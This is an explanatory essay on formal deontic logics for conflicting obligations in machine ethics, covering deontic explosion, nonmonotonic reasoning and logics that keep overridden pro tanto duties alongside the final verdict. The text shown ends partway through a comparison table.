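# Formal logics of conflicting obligations in machine ethics

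## Why does a clash of duties break the standard logic of obligation?

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its modern form goes back to a system that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. Ethicists use it to examine moral arguments, and computer scientists use it to work out what a set of rules requires of the agents subject to it. It is also useful in machine ethics, the attempt to build artificial agents that behave acceptably, because a program that follows rules needs a way to derive from them what it should do now.

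Duties can clash. Suppose an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and, on the way, comes across a drowning child whom nobody else can reach. The promise (P) creates a duty to meet the friend (M), the child's need (N) creates a duty to rescue the child (R), and there is no time for both. Most people would readily say that the agent should save the child and explain to the friend later. Yet standard deontic logic cannot describe the case, because the two duties lead to a contradiction in it. The simplest way of removing the contradiction has the consequence that the agent has a duty to do everything.

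### Truth in every ideal world

The standard system adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. O(M) reads "it ought to be that the agent meets the friend". The operator is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has its ideal alternatives, the worlds in which everything that ought to happen does happen. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, define O(A) as true at a world when A is true in all of that world's ideal alternatives. A side condition guarantees that every world has at least one ideal alternative.

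Three principles follow from this. The first is closure under consequence. If A entails B, and A holds in every ideal world, then B does too, so O(A) yields O(B). The second is what philosophers call agglomeration. If A and B each hold in every ideal world, so does "A and B", so O(A) and O(B) together yield O(A and B). The third is that O(A) and O(not A) are never true together, because A would then have to be both true and false in at least one ideal world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* lists this third principle as the "No Conflicts" axiom, and many authors call it axiom D.

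Logicians often build the system from axioms instead of worlds. The version that Pigozzi and van der Torre give has axiom D, an axiom K that leads from O(if A then B) and O(A) to O(B), and a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory. Agglomeration follows from K and this rule. Since "if A, then if B, then A and B" is a logical truth, the rule makes it obligatory, and two uses of K then lead from O(A) and O(B) to O(A and B). The handbook chapter *Deontic Logic* calls the label "standard" a misnomer by now, because the system has been heavily criticized over what an agent should do after breaking a duty, but it is still the benchmark for its rivals.

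### Two duties, one contradiction

Put the lunch and the rescue into this system.

1. O(M), because of the promise.
2. O(R), because of the child.
3. R excludes M: in every world where the agent carries out the rescue, the agent misses the lunch.
4. O(not M), from 2 and 3 by closure.
5. Not O(not M), from 1 by the no-conflict axiom.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. (Closure has to cover what the circumstances make unavoidable here, and not only what follows by pure logic, since nothing in logic stops a fast enough swimmer from getting to lunch.)

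*Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (Goble 2013) presents this argument alongside a second one that needs neither closure nor the no-conflict axiom. Agglomeration combines O(M) and O(R) into O(M and R). If "ought" implies "can", it follows that the agent can do both, but in the story the agent cannot. A logic that allows duties to clash must therefore weaken closure or the no-conflict axiom to block the first argument, and agglomeration or "ought implies can" to block the second.

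The logical problem remains even though the child obviously comes first, because neither argument has a premise about which duty matters more and O does not represent degrees of obligation. An agent who sees at once what to do therefore faces the same problem as one torn between two equally solemn promises.

### From one clash to every duty

The quickest repair is to drop the no-conflict axiom and keep the rest of the logic. E. J. Lemmon's 1962 proposal amounts to this, because Lemmon denied that "ought" implies "can", and that principle is equivalent to the no-conflict axiom given closure and agglomeration. O(M) and O(not M) can then both be true, but further consequences still follow from them under the remaining rules.

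1. O(M) and O(not M), as before.
2. O(M and not M), by agglomeration.
3. "M and not M" entails every sentence whatever, because in classical logic a contradiction does. It entails, for instance, B: "the agent sets fire to the restaurant".
4. O(B), by closure.

The proof works for any B, so everything is obligatory, a result called deontic explosion. In an ideal world, the agent would have to both keep and miss the lunch appointment, so no ideal world exists. Without the guarantee of at least one ideal world, the set of ideal worlds is empty, and any sentence is true in every member of an empty set. The agent still has a duty to rescue the child, but now also has a duty to let the child drown.

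Philosophers take explosion as a sign that some principle is wrong, but in a program it is also a practical failure, because a planner that looks for an action among its obligations will find every action there. *How to Act?* (Peterson, 2020) argues that conflicts of obligation do happen, and that a logic that explodes would then leave artificial agents free to do anything. In Peterson's example, a self-driving car's route leads straight on, but the traffic light is red and a police officer is waving the car to the right, into the path of a pedestrian the officer has not seen. The car should brake. Peterson favours logics that block explosion by giving up certain classical rules of inference, but concedes that this is only a partial solution. The car no longer has a duty to do everything, but it still has no answer about what to do, so someone outside the system has to decide which obligation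 takes priority.

### What each repair gives up

A repaired logic must also stay useful, so Goble asks that it preserve some arguments that look plainly valid, in addition to being consistent and avoiding explosion. In the most discussed example, the law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and his religion requires him not to fight, so he ought to perform alternative service. In a simpler example, Jones ought to tell a joke and sing a song at a party, so Jones ought to tell a joke.

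These are the main ways out, nearly all of which abandon the no-conflict axiom as well:

| Principle given up | Does a clash still explode? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Ought implies can" | Yes, everything becomes obligatory | The logic is useless after any clash |
| Agglomeration | No | Smith's duty to serve no longer follows |
| Agglomeration, but only for duties that exclude each other | Yes, everything possible becomes obligatory | As in the first row, short of impossible acts |
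| Closure, together with "ought implies can" | No | Neither Smith's duty nor Jones's follows |
| Closure, but only for duties that meet a contrary duty | No | Smith's and Jones's arguments need an extra premise |
| "A contradiction entails everything" | The proof loses its third step | Classical logic no longer holds |

Agglomeration is the principle philosophers have most often given up. Bernard Williams rejected every use of it in 1965, and Bas van Fraassen's logic of moral dilemmas followed in 1973. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of moral conflict but finds the blanket ban too crude. In Smith's case, for example, the duty to serve can be derived only by combining the legal duty with the religious one.

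Agglomerating only those duties that an agent can fulfil together is a natural compromise, but it still makes arson obligatory. By closure, O(M) gives O(M or B) and O(not M) gives O(not M or B), where B is again arson. An agent can satisfy both of these by setting the fire, so the restricted rule combines them. Setting the fire is also the only way to satisfy both, so O(B) follows again. The restriction therefore excludes only impossible duties.

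Limiting closure works better. In a family of logics that Goble developed, a duty to do A passes on to its consequences only if there is no duty against A. Smith's argument is then valid once we add the premise that he has no contrary duty to fight. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, object that these logics approach the strength of the standard one only if the user supplies such premises, which is awkward for a machine that is supposed to reason unattended. Goble has also become less favourable to them, partly because of the case of Roberts, who ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, and who also ought to withhold the taxes and volunteer with the homeless. Only the duties about taxes conflict, so one would expect the duties to register and to volunteer to follow, but the logic cannot derive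 both.

The patches keep failing for a general reason. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, starts from two inferences that seem faultless. One is Smith's. The other is that drivers who ought to stay below fifty miles per hour ought to stay below a hundred. This relies on closure, a special case of which leads from O(A) to O(A or B). In the clash, O(M) yields O(M or B). This duty and O(not M) have the same form as Smith's two duties, so together they yield O(B). The clash leads to explosion in these two steps, without agglomeration.

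Nair needs only two properties of logical consequence to chain the steps together. Monotonicity means that adding premises never removes a conclusion, and cut means that a conclusion already reached can be used as a premise. Nair argues that any relation of strict logical consequence has both properties, so no deontic logic in the strict sense can keep the two inferences and avoid explosion.

One can reject the inference from O(A) to O(A or B), which is already suspect because it leads from a duty to mail a letter to a duty to mail it or burn it, a puzzle due to Alf Ross. Nair replies that a popular treatment of Ross's puzzle keeps the inference and explains its oddity by the conventions of conversation, and that the speed-limit argument is hard to save without the inference. This reply is not decisive, but it does show that few options remain. Anyone who keeps both inferences has to give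 up monotonicity or cut.

### Conclusions that new facts can withdraw

Much everyday reasoning already does without monotonicity. People told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the conclusion, although nothing they heard earlier was false. They can do this because "birds fly" is a default, a rule of the form "if A, then normally B", rather than a universal law. A consequence relation is nonmonotonic when a conclusion can follow from some premises but no longer follow once another premise is added. A good nonmonotonic logic should also withdraw only the conclusions that the new premise undermines. Penguins are exceptional birds in that they do not fly, but they have wings, so it should still follow that Tweety has wings.

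Horty (1993), in *Deontic Logic as Founded on Nonmonotonic Logic*, proposed nonmonotonic consequence as a better foundation for everyday normative reasoning than the usual modal one, for both conflicting and conditional duties. Horty continued to argue for this in 1994 and for two decades after. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, still treats the argument as the challenge to meet, and repeats Horty's example of three rules of table manners: do not eat with your fingers; put your napkin on your lap; if the dish is asparagus, eat it with your fingers.

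Given only the first rule, a child at the table should conclude that eating asparagus with fingers is wrong too, because a rule that stopped applying whenever a new detail came up would guide nobody. Once the child learns the third rule, that conclusion must be dropped, but the napkin rule still applies. This is the same pattern as in the penguin example, with fingers in place of flight and the napkin in place of wings. No monotonic logic reproduces it directly, because in such a logic a conclusion drawn from the first rule alone would still hold after the third was added.

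The ideal-world picture has a further difficulty with the same rules. Extended to conditional duties, it ranks worlds from better to worse, and "if A, then B ought to be" is true when B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds. The first rule implies that nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall, and the third implies that everybody does in the best worlds with asparagus. If one of the best worlds overall had asparagus, it would also be one of the best asparagus worlds, and its diners would both use and not use their fingers. The best worlds therefore contain no asparagus, so one ought not to have asparagus. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception, in which a harmless circumstance is forbidden merely because a rule makes an exception for it.

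Not everyone draws Horty's conclusion. Goble and others keep a monotonic logic and treat everyday inferences as abbreviated, with an unstated premise that nothing in the case interferes. Parent tries to combine the two approaches, keeping ranked worlds for conditional duties but adding a second ranking, by how normal a world is, and a nonmonotonic layer. In both approaches, a general duty applies to a new case only if nothing interferes. They differ over whether the reasoner must state that condition or may presume it. Presuming it is more practical for an agent that cannot list every possible obstacle in advance.

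The lunch case partly fits the pattern. From the promise alone, it follows that the agent ought to meet the friend. That conclusion should be withdrawn when we add that a child is drowning, and restored when we add that a lifeguard has already pulled the child out. But penguins are a kind of bird and asparagus is a kind of food, so in those examples there is an obvious reason for the narrower rule to override the broader one. The duty to rescue is not a special case of the duty to keep a promise. Nothing in the form of the two duties shows which conclusion to withdraw, so a nonmonotonic logic given only P, N and the two duties provides as much basis for withdrawing the rescue as the lunch. An ethical theory or whoever programs the agent has to supply the ranking of R above M as a further premise.

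## What would it take for a logic to keep an overridden duty?

If the programmer ranks the rescue (R) above the lunch (M), a program using a nonmonotonic logic can correctly derive that the agent ought to save the child. It is less clear what should happen to the duty to meet the friend. The program could retain that duty in several ways or discard it completely, and the agent's behavior during the rescue would look the same.

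The demand that something should remain of an overridden duty comes from moral philosophy. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross of the letter puzzle) discusses nearly the same case, in which someone breaks a trivial promise to meet a friend in order to prevent a serious accident. In Ross's view, the promise-breaker acts rightly but still recognises a duty to keep the promise, feels compunction, and must make it up to the friend somehow. Bernard Williams's 1965 essay *Ethical consistency* compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire, and criticises theories in which the losing "ought" vanishes. Fives (2024) replies that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

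Philosophers now usually call a duty of this kind pro tanto, meaning that it counts in favour of an act but other duties can outweigh it. Ross called it "prima facie" and apologised for the term because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist. The all-things-considered ought is what the agent should do given all the relevant duties.

### Four questions about the promise

"Keeping" the weaker duty could mean any of four things, so there are four questions to put to a logic after an override.

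1. Is the promise still in the theory? The agent has a general rule, "if you promised to meet someone, meet them", and the rescue should not delete it. Otherwise the agent will miss next week's lunch too.
2. Is it marked as applying today? The theory also contains rules that have no bearing on today, such as a rule about repaying debts when the agent owes nothing. Something should distinguish the promise from these.
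3. Can the agent derive "I ought, pro tanto, to meet my friend"? A mark is something a programmer can find by inspecting the system. A derived conclusion is a sentence of the logic itself, and other rules can use it as a premise.
4. Does the promise change what the agent ought to do next? It might require a call, an apology or a new date, or it might require the agent to hurry to the restaurant for coffee once the child is safe.

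A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. A rulebook that nobody consults passes only the first.

Pietroski (1993), in *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory*, gives a reason to think that an overridden duty persists and can give rise to new duties. Morty has promised to meet a friend at the station by three o'clock, but on the way he finds an injured child in an alley and ought to help. Once the child is in the ambulance, Morty has a pro tanto duty to tell the friend about the delay, which Pietroski explains by the fact that the duty to meet the friend never went away. Pietroski compares duties to physical forces. A ball pushed equally hard from north and south stays where it is, but the forces still act on it and may even crush it. Similarly, a duty that doesn't determine what the agent ought to do can have other effects. Pietroski offers only the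 beginning of an account, and notes that Judith Thomson's work casts doubt on whether every overridden duty leaves a new one behind. For Thomson, what matters is whether the agent has violated someone's right.

### Principles that always count and principles with exceptions

Whether the duty to keep a promise remains once it is overridden depends partly on how one reads the principle "keep your promises". Knoks, in *Moral Principles*, formally models two readings and applies both to a case where a promised dinner conflicts with saving a drowning child. On the contributory reading, a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, though something else may count for more. On the hedged reading, the principle itself lists exceptions, such as when someone's life is at stake.

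The contributory model uses defaults. One leads from the promise (P) to M, and another from the child's need (N) to R. The second is stronger in this case, though the order could be reversed in a different case. Deriving the verdict then takes four steps.

1. P and N are both true, so both defaults are triggered.
2. A default is outweighed if some triggered default that conflicts with it is at least as strong. M and R exclude each other, so the promise default is outweighed.
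3. A default is binding if it is triggered and not outweighed. Only the rescue default is binding.
4. The agent ought to do whatever follows from the conclusions of the binding defaults. This gives O(R) and not O(M).

Knoks calls P a reason for M whenever a triggered default leads from P to M. Step 2 does not change which defaults are triggered, so the promise is still a reason to go to lunch, though it is outweighed.

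In the hedged model, the promise rule leads directly from P to O(M), but has N as an exception. The rescue rule leads from N to O(R). Since N is true, the exception blocks the promise rule. O(R) is again the only result, but on this reading the two principles never really conflicted.

Suppose a street sign forbids parking except on Sundays. A driver who parks there on a Sunday overrides no duty and owes nobody an explanation, because the ban does not cover Sundays. If the principle about promises works like the parking ban, the rescuer is in the same position as the driver, and the friend at the restaurant has no grounds for complaint. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objects on these grounds that hedged principles cannot account for reasons that remain after being outweighed.

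Knoks disagrees. The hedged model stores a rule's condition and its exceptions separately, so one can check whether the condition holds before looking at the exceptions. In the drowning case it does hold. The promise rule is therefore triggered but blocked, P counts as a defeated reason for M, and N counts as what defeats it. Knoks also proves that the two models are closely equivalent. To turn contributory defaults into hedged rules, one gives each rule a list of exceptions consisting of the conditions of every conflicting rule that is at least as strong. One can also translate back, provided that the exceptions are all of this kind. The two versions agree on what is a reason for what, on which reasons are defeated and by what, and on what the agent ought to do. (The proof assumes that of any two conflicting rules, one is at least as strong as the other.)

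This answers Dancy only if the exceptions are stored separately. A programmer could just as easily write the single rule "if P and not N, then O(M)". As long as the agent knows whether a child needs rescuing, this rule yields the same verdicts. But when N is true, the rule's condition is false, so the rule is not triggered, and by Knoks's definition the promise is not a reason for anything. Dancy's charge is correct for this version. Two programs that always act alike can therefore differ in whether an overridden promise still counts as a reason.

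If someone extracted the lunch promise by threats, most people would say that the agent has no reason at all to go. A purely contributory theory has to treat even this promise as a reason that something else outweighs. Knoks therefore adds a mixed model, in which principles contribute weight but can also have exceptions. In this model, a threat excludes the promise altogether, whereas a drowning child's need outweighs it. With hedged rules, Knoks distinguishes the two cases by checking whether the exception is also the condition of a conflicting rule. The child's need is the condition of a rule that requires the rescue, which conflicts with going to lunch, but no rule leads from the threat to anything that competes with lunch.

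Here is how the promise fares after the rescue:

| Question | Contributory defaults | Exceptions stored separately | Exceptions written into the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in the theory? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marked as applying today? | Yes, as outweighed | Yes, as defeated | No |
| Derivable as a pro tanto duty? | No | No | No |
| Able to change what comes next? | No | No | No |

The third row reflects the fact that the only "ought" in the language of Knoks's models is the all-things-considered one. The models identify defeated reasons exactly, and a reader can establish that the promise is one by checking which rules are triggered, but the agent cannot derive a sentence to that effect. The last row follows from how the models compute conclusions. A defeated rule contributes nothing to them, so no duty to call the friend results unless the programmer adds a rule for it.

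### Is the verdict enough for a machine?

An engineer might reasonably say that the agent needs only the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a theory as action-guiding if it sorts the agent's options into forbidden, permissible and obligatory ones. A theory fails to give unique guidance if it recommends incompatible acts, or none. For the agent at the pond, "save the child" is enough guidance. Adding "and you ought, pro tanto, to be at the restaurant" gives it nothing more to do, and may cause harm if a planner treats every "ought" as a goal.

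The engineer can handle the apology with a separate rule, such as "if you miss an appointment, call". An example of Simon Blackburn's, reported in the encyclopedia, gives this some philosophical support. A coach rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. The coach never had a duty to pick Belinda, but should still talk to her, encourage her and offer tips. If duties to make up for something can arise where no duty was overridden, a machine can have them without keeping overridden duties.

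Whether the engineer is right depends partly on what a deontic logic is for. If it only has to work out what the agent should do, it can drop the promise as long as the verdict is right. If it should also describe the duties that bear on the agent's situation, dropping the promise is a mistake, because the friend did have a claim on the agent.

The case for dropping an overridden duty is strongest when the agent makes a single decision and then stops. Most agents go on acting, and other people have to deal with what they did. This gives three reasons to keep the weaker duty, but they do not all require the logic to keep it in the same way.

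The stronger duty may lapse while the overridden one can still be fulfilled. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that one should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. As the encyclopedia points out, the borrower can still return it later, when the friend is no longer dangerous. An agent that deleted the duty when it was overridden would never return the weapon. Similarly, if a lifeguard pulls the child out while there is still time for lunch, the agent should go to lunch. But this requires only that the rule and the fact of the promise stay in the theory and that the agent work out its duties again when the facts change, so the overridden duty doesn't need a mark. The agents at risk are those that keep a list of current tasks and cross off any that are overridden.

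People will also want explanations. Pietroski holds that pro tanto duties explain the verdict, much as selection, drift and mutation together explain how a population evolves. An agent that stores only "save the child" cannot tell the friend what the promise was weighed against, or that it was weighed at all. The engineer could recover some of this by running the program again with N set to false. The duty to go to lunch would reappear, which would show that the child was the reason it had disappeared. However, in the case of the promise made under threat, the duty also reappears when the threat is set to false. The test therefore identifies what blocked the promise, but not whether the agent owed the friend anything. To find that out, the program must also check whether the blocking fact supports a conflicting duty, which amounts to reconstructing the mark that the engineer wanted to do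 without.

Checking compliance raises a similar problem. Suppose three agents miss a lunch. One had promised to come but rescued a child instead, one had promised under threat, and one had never promised. If the log lists only all-things-considered obligations, an auditor will find no breaches. On Pietroski's account, the rescuer violated a pro tanto duty, though permissibly. An auditor has good reason to want such cases on record, because an agent that justifiably breaks many promises may have a badly chosen ranking of duties. Ross thought we can be certain of the general principles of duty but can have only a more or less probable opinion about which duty prevails in a particular case. If he is right, a log of verdicts alone records the judgments most likely to be wrong and omits the overridden duties an auditor would need to correct them.

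The separate rule for apologies gives the wrong result in the same cases. "If you miss an appointment, call" would have the agent apologise to the person who made the threats, and to a friend who had already cancelled. The programmer can add exceptions, but the promise principle already needs most of them, and someone has to keep the two lists consistent. It would be simpler to write one rule that applies whenever the agent had a pro tanto duty to meet someone and did not do so. This rule would cover broken promises but not every case, since Blackburn's coach shows that some follow-up duties do not arise from an earlier duty. Because the rule's condition mentions a pro tanto duty, the agent must be able to derive one, and a mark that a programmer can inspect is not enough. The logic needs a way to express "ought, pro tanto" alongside the final "ought".

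## How can a logic separate pro tanto duties from the final verdict?

A logic with only one "ought" must either count the lunch among the agent's obligations, where it clashes with the rescue, or leave it out. Several logicians avoid this choice by using one symbol for what the agent ought to do pro tanto and another for what it ought to do all things considered. McNamara and Prakken, in an *Introduction* to deontic logic and its uses in computer science, trace the usual link between the two to Ross, for whom an actual obligation is a prima facie obligation that nothing overrides. The systems differ mainly in whether pro tanto oughts are only written in by the programmer at the start, or whether the agent can also infer them and reason from them.

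### Pro tanto oughts as premises

Horty's *Reasoning with Moral Conflicts* (*Noûs*, 2003) gives the simplest version. Horty writes a pro tanto ought as !(B/A), meaning that, given A, B ought to be the case unless a more important consideration opposes it. The all-things-considered ought, ○(B/A), means that B ought to be the case in circumstances A once everything relevant has been considered. The programmer supplies a set of !-statements and a priority ordering, which may leave some pairs unranked. Three definitions then determine the verdict in circumstances X.

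- !(B/A) is triggered if X entails A.
- A triggered ought is overridden if another triggered ought ranks above it and the agent cannot satisfy both in X.
- An ought is binding if it is triggered and not overridden.

If the agent can satisfy all the binding oughts together, the all-things-considered oughts are whatever follows from their contents. Horty has two rules for cases where the agent can't, the conflict account and the disjunctive account. Both give the same result when the binding oughts are compatible.

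1. The programmer enters !(M/P) and !(R/N), and ranks !(R/N) higher.
2. The circumstances X are that P and N are true and that M and R exclude each other.
3. X entails both P and N, so both oughts are triggered.
4. !(R/N) ranks higher and R excludes M, so !(M/P) is overridden. Nothing overrides !(R/N), so it alone is binding.
5. The verdict is ○(R/X). Since R excludes M, ○(not M/X) follows as well.

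If a lifeguard already has the child, N is false, so only !(M/P) is triggered and the agent ought to go to lunch. The procedure closely resembles Knoks's contributory defaults, except that for Horty only a strictly stronger ought can override another.

The logic derives ○(R/X) as a conclusion, whereas the programmer enters !(M/P) in a list, and no rule of the logic adds to that list. This prevents explosion among the pro tanto oughts, because the proof of explosion relies on inferring a duty to go to lunch or burn down the restaurant from a duty to go to lunch, and the logic doesn't allow that inference for !-statements. But it also blocks harmless inferences. Suppose Jones ought, pro tanto, to tell a joke and sing a song at the party, and a sleeping baby gives him a stronger duty not to sing. The stronger duty overrides the whole ought, including the joke, unless the programmer entered the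 joke and the song separately.

The agent also cannot express "my promise gives me a pro tanto duty today". The entry !(M/P) stays in the list even on days when nobody has promised anything. A programmer can work out whether the entry is triggered, but the agent cannot use that fact as the condition of a further ought, such as one to apologise.

### An ought that the agent can derive

In *Reason-based Deontic Logic* (2020), Giordani makes the pro tanto ought an operator with its own rules. A model starts from the situations still open to the agent, which in the lunch case are going to lunch, rescuing the child, and doing neither. Giordani treats a proposition as the set of situations in which it is true, and sorts the propositions that reasons support into three collections.

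- Basic reasons support propositions directly. Here they support M and R.
- Combined reasons come from joining basic reasons that are compatible, or from pooling reasons that support the same thing in different ways. M and R are incompatible, so the agent gets no reason to do both, but does get a combined reason for "M or R".
- Strong reasons are the combined reasons that the agent selects after deliberation. Here the agent selects R and rejects M.

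All three collections also include a trivial proposition that is true in every open situation.

The operators, whose names here spell out Giordani's abbreviations, describe these collections. Basic(A), Combined(A) and Strong(A) mean that A belongs to the collection of that name. Derived(A) means that some combined reason entails A. Final(A), the all-things-considered ought, is true when, for every strong reason X, some strong reason Y entails both X and A.

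In the lunch case, the only strong reasons are R and the trivial one. R entails both R and not M, so Final(R) and Final(not M) are true. No strong reason entails M, so Final(M) is false. Basic(M) remains true because selecting strong reasons does not alter the basic ones. The agent can therefore correctly assert both "I have a reason to go to lunch" and "I ought to rescue the child".

In Giordani's example, Alice has made equally important promises to dine with Bob and with Carl, but would rather not dine with them together because Bob dislikes Carl. If she selects no reasons over others, she ought to dine with one or the other, but with neither in particular. If she selects the reasons that favour Bob, she ought to dine with Bob and not Carl, but she still has a reason to dine with Carl.

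The two oughts are linked by the rule that Final(A) implies Derived(A), so every verdict has a supporting reason. The converse fails, as the lunch example shows. Giordani also proves that Final satisfies all the principles of standard deontic logic, including the no-conflict axiom, plus two axioms about nested oughts. Standard deontic logic therefore works well for verdicts, even though it cannot describe conflicting duties.

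Giordani leaves open how the agent selects the strong reasons. Giordani shows that Horty's ranked defaults can make the selection, at least when there are finitely many rules, but prefers to leave the ranking out of the models. Giordani acknowledges that this makes the models more flexible but less transparent. A reader can tell from a model that the lunch was not selected, but not that the rescue outranked it.

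### Is a reason for lunch a reason for lunch or arson?

Once an agent can derive pro tanto oughts, its designers must decide whether closure and agglomeration apply to them. Designers of legal rule systems face the same choice, as Governatori and Mullins note in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*. If a reason for something is also a reason for whatever it entails, and compatible reasons combine, explosion returns for reasons. Suppose an agent has a reason to go to lunch and a reason not to go. The first is also a reason for "lunch or arson", which combines with the second to give a reason for arson. A pro tanto reason for arson is less alarming than an obligation, but a theory on which every conflict creates reasons for everything cannot explain which considerations bear on a decision.

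Nair (2015), in *Conflicting reasons, unconflicting 'ought's*, concludes that a solution must distinguish derivative reasons from nonderivative ones. Giordani's operators make this distinction. Compatible combined reasons agglomerate, and derived reasons pass to their logical consequences, but neither kind does both. The argument for arson therefore fails, because "lunch or arson" has only derived support and so cannot combine with anything.

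The familiar good arguments still work. Smith's duty to fight or serve and his duty not to fight are both basic and compatible, so they combine to give him a derived reason to serve. Jones has a derived reason to tell the joke. Roberts, whose duties conflict only over taxes, has one derived reason to register for national service and another to volunteer with the homeless. Goble's restriction on closure could not yield both reasons. But Roberts has no derived reason to do both things, although doing both is possible, because the logic does not agglomerate derived reasons.

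Giordani also objects to restricting closure on other grounds. If there is a reason for lunch and a reason for the rescue, there should be a reason to do at least one of them. A logic that stops a reason from extending to its consequences whenever a contrary reason exists cannot derive this from either duty, because the two duties conflict. Yet an agent torn between two duties ought to know at least this much. This seems a good argument for restricting agglomeration instead.

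However, the results now depend on how the programmer divides up the reasons. In the case of the sleeping baby, Jones keeps a derived reason to tell the joke, but Final(joke) is false because the only reason that entails it also requires the song. If the programmer enters the joke and the song as separate basic reasons, Jones ought to tell the joke. Either answer could be right, since Jones may have promised two independent turns or a comic song that makes no sense without the joke that introduces it. No rule of logic can settle which, so someone has to decide whether the promise is one reason or two.

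Smith's pattern of argument can start from a final ought, but only if the reason that rules out one of the options is strong. Otherwise, Final(R) would lead to Final(R or arson), the promise, though rejected, would count as a reason against R, and the agent would again have a reason for arson.

### Reasons with names

Basic(M) means that there is a reason for lunch, but does not identify it. Federico Faroldi and Tudor Protopopescu identify reasons explicitly in a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (ed. Maranhão, Peterson et al., 2023). They use justification logic, in which t:A means "t is a reason for A". The application axiom combines two reasons into one. If t is a reason for "if A, then B", and s is a reason for A, then the compound t·s is a reason for B.

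In their semantics, a reason is the set of sentences it supports. In their example, which closely resembles the lunch case, someone has promised to meet a friend in the main square at three, but on the way is the only passer-by when a biker is seriously hurt. The same semantics applies to the lunch case, where the promise p supports M and the child's need n supports both R and "not M".

A relation, written >, then ranks one set of reasons above another. O(A), here the all-things-considered ought, is true when the set of reasons for A outranks the set of reasons for "not A". If {n} > {p}, the agent ought not to go to lunch, but p:M is still true because p supports M regardless of the ranking. Unless the promise also counts as a reason against the rescue, R, there are no reasons against R, and the modeller must specify that {n} outranks the empty set for O(R) to be true.

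Faroldi and Protopopescu compare sets of reasons because they do not want to assume how reasons add up. If missing the appointment would cause more people to be injured, that reason and the promise might together outrank the need to help the biker. They also put no conditions on the relation that ranks these sets, so that users can supply their own ethical theory. The relation may therefore run in a circle and give no verdict. It may also hold in both directions, making O(A) and O(not A) both true, a conflict that can never arise between Giordani's final oughts.

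The axiom O(A) → (t:A ≻ s:¬A) links the two oughts, where ≻ expresses the comparison inside the language. It means that if the agent ought to do A, the reasons for A outrank the reasons against it. The truth conditions also support the converse, but the converse is not among the axioms. A program that reasoned from these axioms alone could use a comparison to reject a proposed verdict but could never reach one, so a programmer would have to add the converse. The axiom also doesn't guarantee that a verdict has any reason behind it, because an unrestricted relation can rank the empty set above another set.

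Closure depends on which logical truths the agent has reasons for. Suppose p is a reason for M, n is a reason for not M, and g is a reason for the logical truth "if M, then if not M, the restaurant burns". By the application axiom, g·p is a reason for "if not M, the restaurant burns", and (g·p)·n is a reason to burn the restaurant. The full system provides a reason for every logical truth, so conflicting reasons generate reasons for everything in that system.

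Faroldi and Protopopescu suggest that realistic deontic systems will include few such reasons or none. A programmer could, for instance, allow the step that Smith needs but not the step from A to "A or B". The programmer then has close control over closure, but has to choose the permitted steps well. The labels help here, since (g·p)·n shows that the supposed reason for arson draws on both sides of a conflict.

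Naming reasons also lets the logic distinguish overriding a reason from excluding it. The child's need overrides the promise, but the promise still counts as a reason, so p:M stays true. If a promise was made under threat, the programmer can exclude it as a reason by adding the rule "if there was a threat, then not p:M".

### A new logic, or an old one with oughts in it?

Neither logic withdraws conclusions by itself. When the agent learns about the child, the modeller has to supply a new selection of strong reasons or a new comparison. Horty's procedure makes this update from a fixed ranking. Prakken asked in 1996 whether such a procedure needs a logic of its own.

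Prakken's paper, *Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning*, compares a special nonmonotonic logic for oughts, of the kind Horty built in the early 1990s, with a combination of standard deontic logic and an existing nonmonotonic logic, Raymond Reiter's default logic. Prakken prefers the combination and, according to Schobbens (1996) in *Deontic reasoning*, argues that it avoids inherent limitations of the special logic. To handle conflicts, the combination uses a framework from Prakken (1993), *An argumentation framework in default logic*, for reasoning from inconsistent information by constructing and comparing arguments for incompatible conclusions.

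In the lunch case, the combined design works as follows.

1. The agent has two defaults: "if P, then normally O(M)" and "if N, then normally O(R)".
2. One argument leads from P to O(M). Another leads from N to O(R), and by closure to O(not M).
3. By the no-conflict axiom, O(M) and O(not M) cannot both be true, so the arguments conflict.
4. The agent prefers the argument from N, and accepts O(R) and O(not M).

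Prakken's system keeps the no-conflict axiom, which a reviewer of his paper found odd in a system meant to analyse moral dilemmas. The axiom is useful there because it lets the system detect a conflict between two arguments, and it only prevents the agent from accepting both conclusions at once. The objection is stronger if the agent should be able to state as true that it has two conflicting duties, since it can't do this with a single obligation operator O that obeys the axiom.

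The combined design can also handle uncertain facts with the same machinery. An agent may have to infer N from a default such as "someone thrashing about in deep water normally needs help", and withdraw N if it sees that the child is playing. Horty's !-statements lead only to oughts, so his approach would need a separate system to establish the facts first.

Having only one operator, O, causes a problem when a duty has been overridden. The default "if O(M) and not M, then normally O(apologise)" would work if the agent simply forgot the lunch. But after the rescue the agent no longer accepts O(M), so the rule doesn't apply in the case the programmer wanted it for. Making the apology depend on P instead would bring back the apologies to people who extracted promises by threats. A better remedy is to add to the default logic a separate pro tanto operator that is not subject to the no-conflict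 axiom.

Applying the four questions to the overridden promise gives these answers:

| Question | Horty's 2003 system | Giordani | Faroldi and Protopopescu | Prakken's combined design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in the theory? | Yes, as !(M/P) | Yes, as a basic reason | Yes, as a named reason | Yes, as a default |
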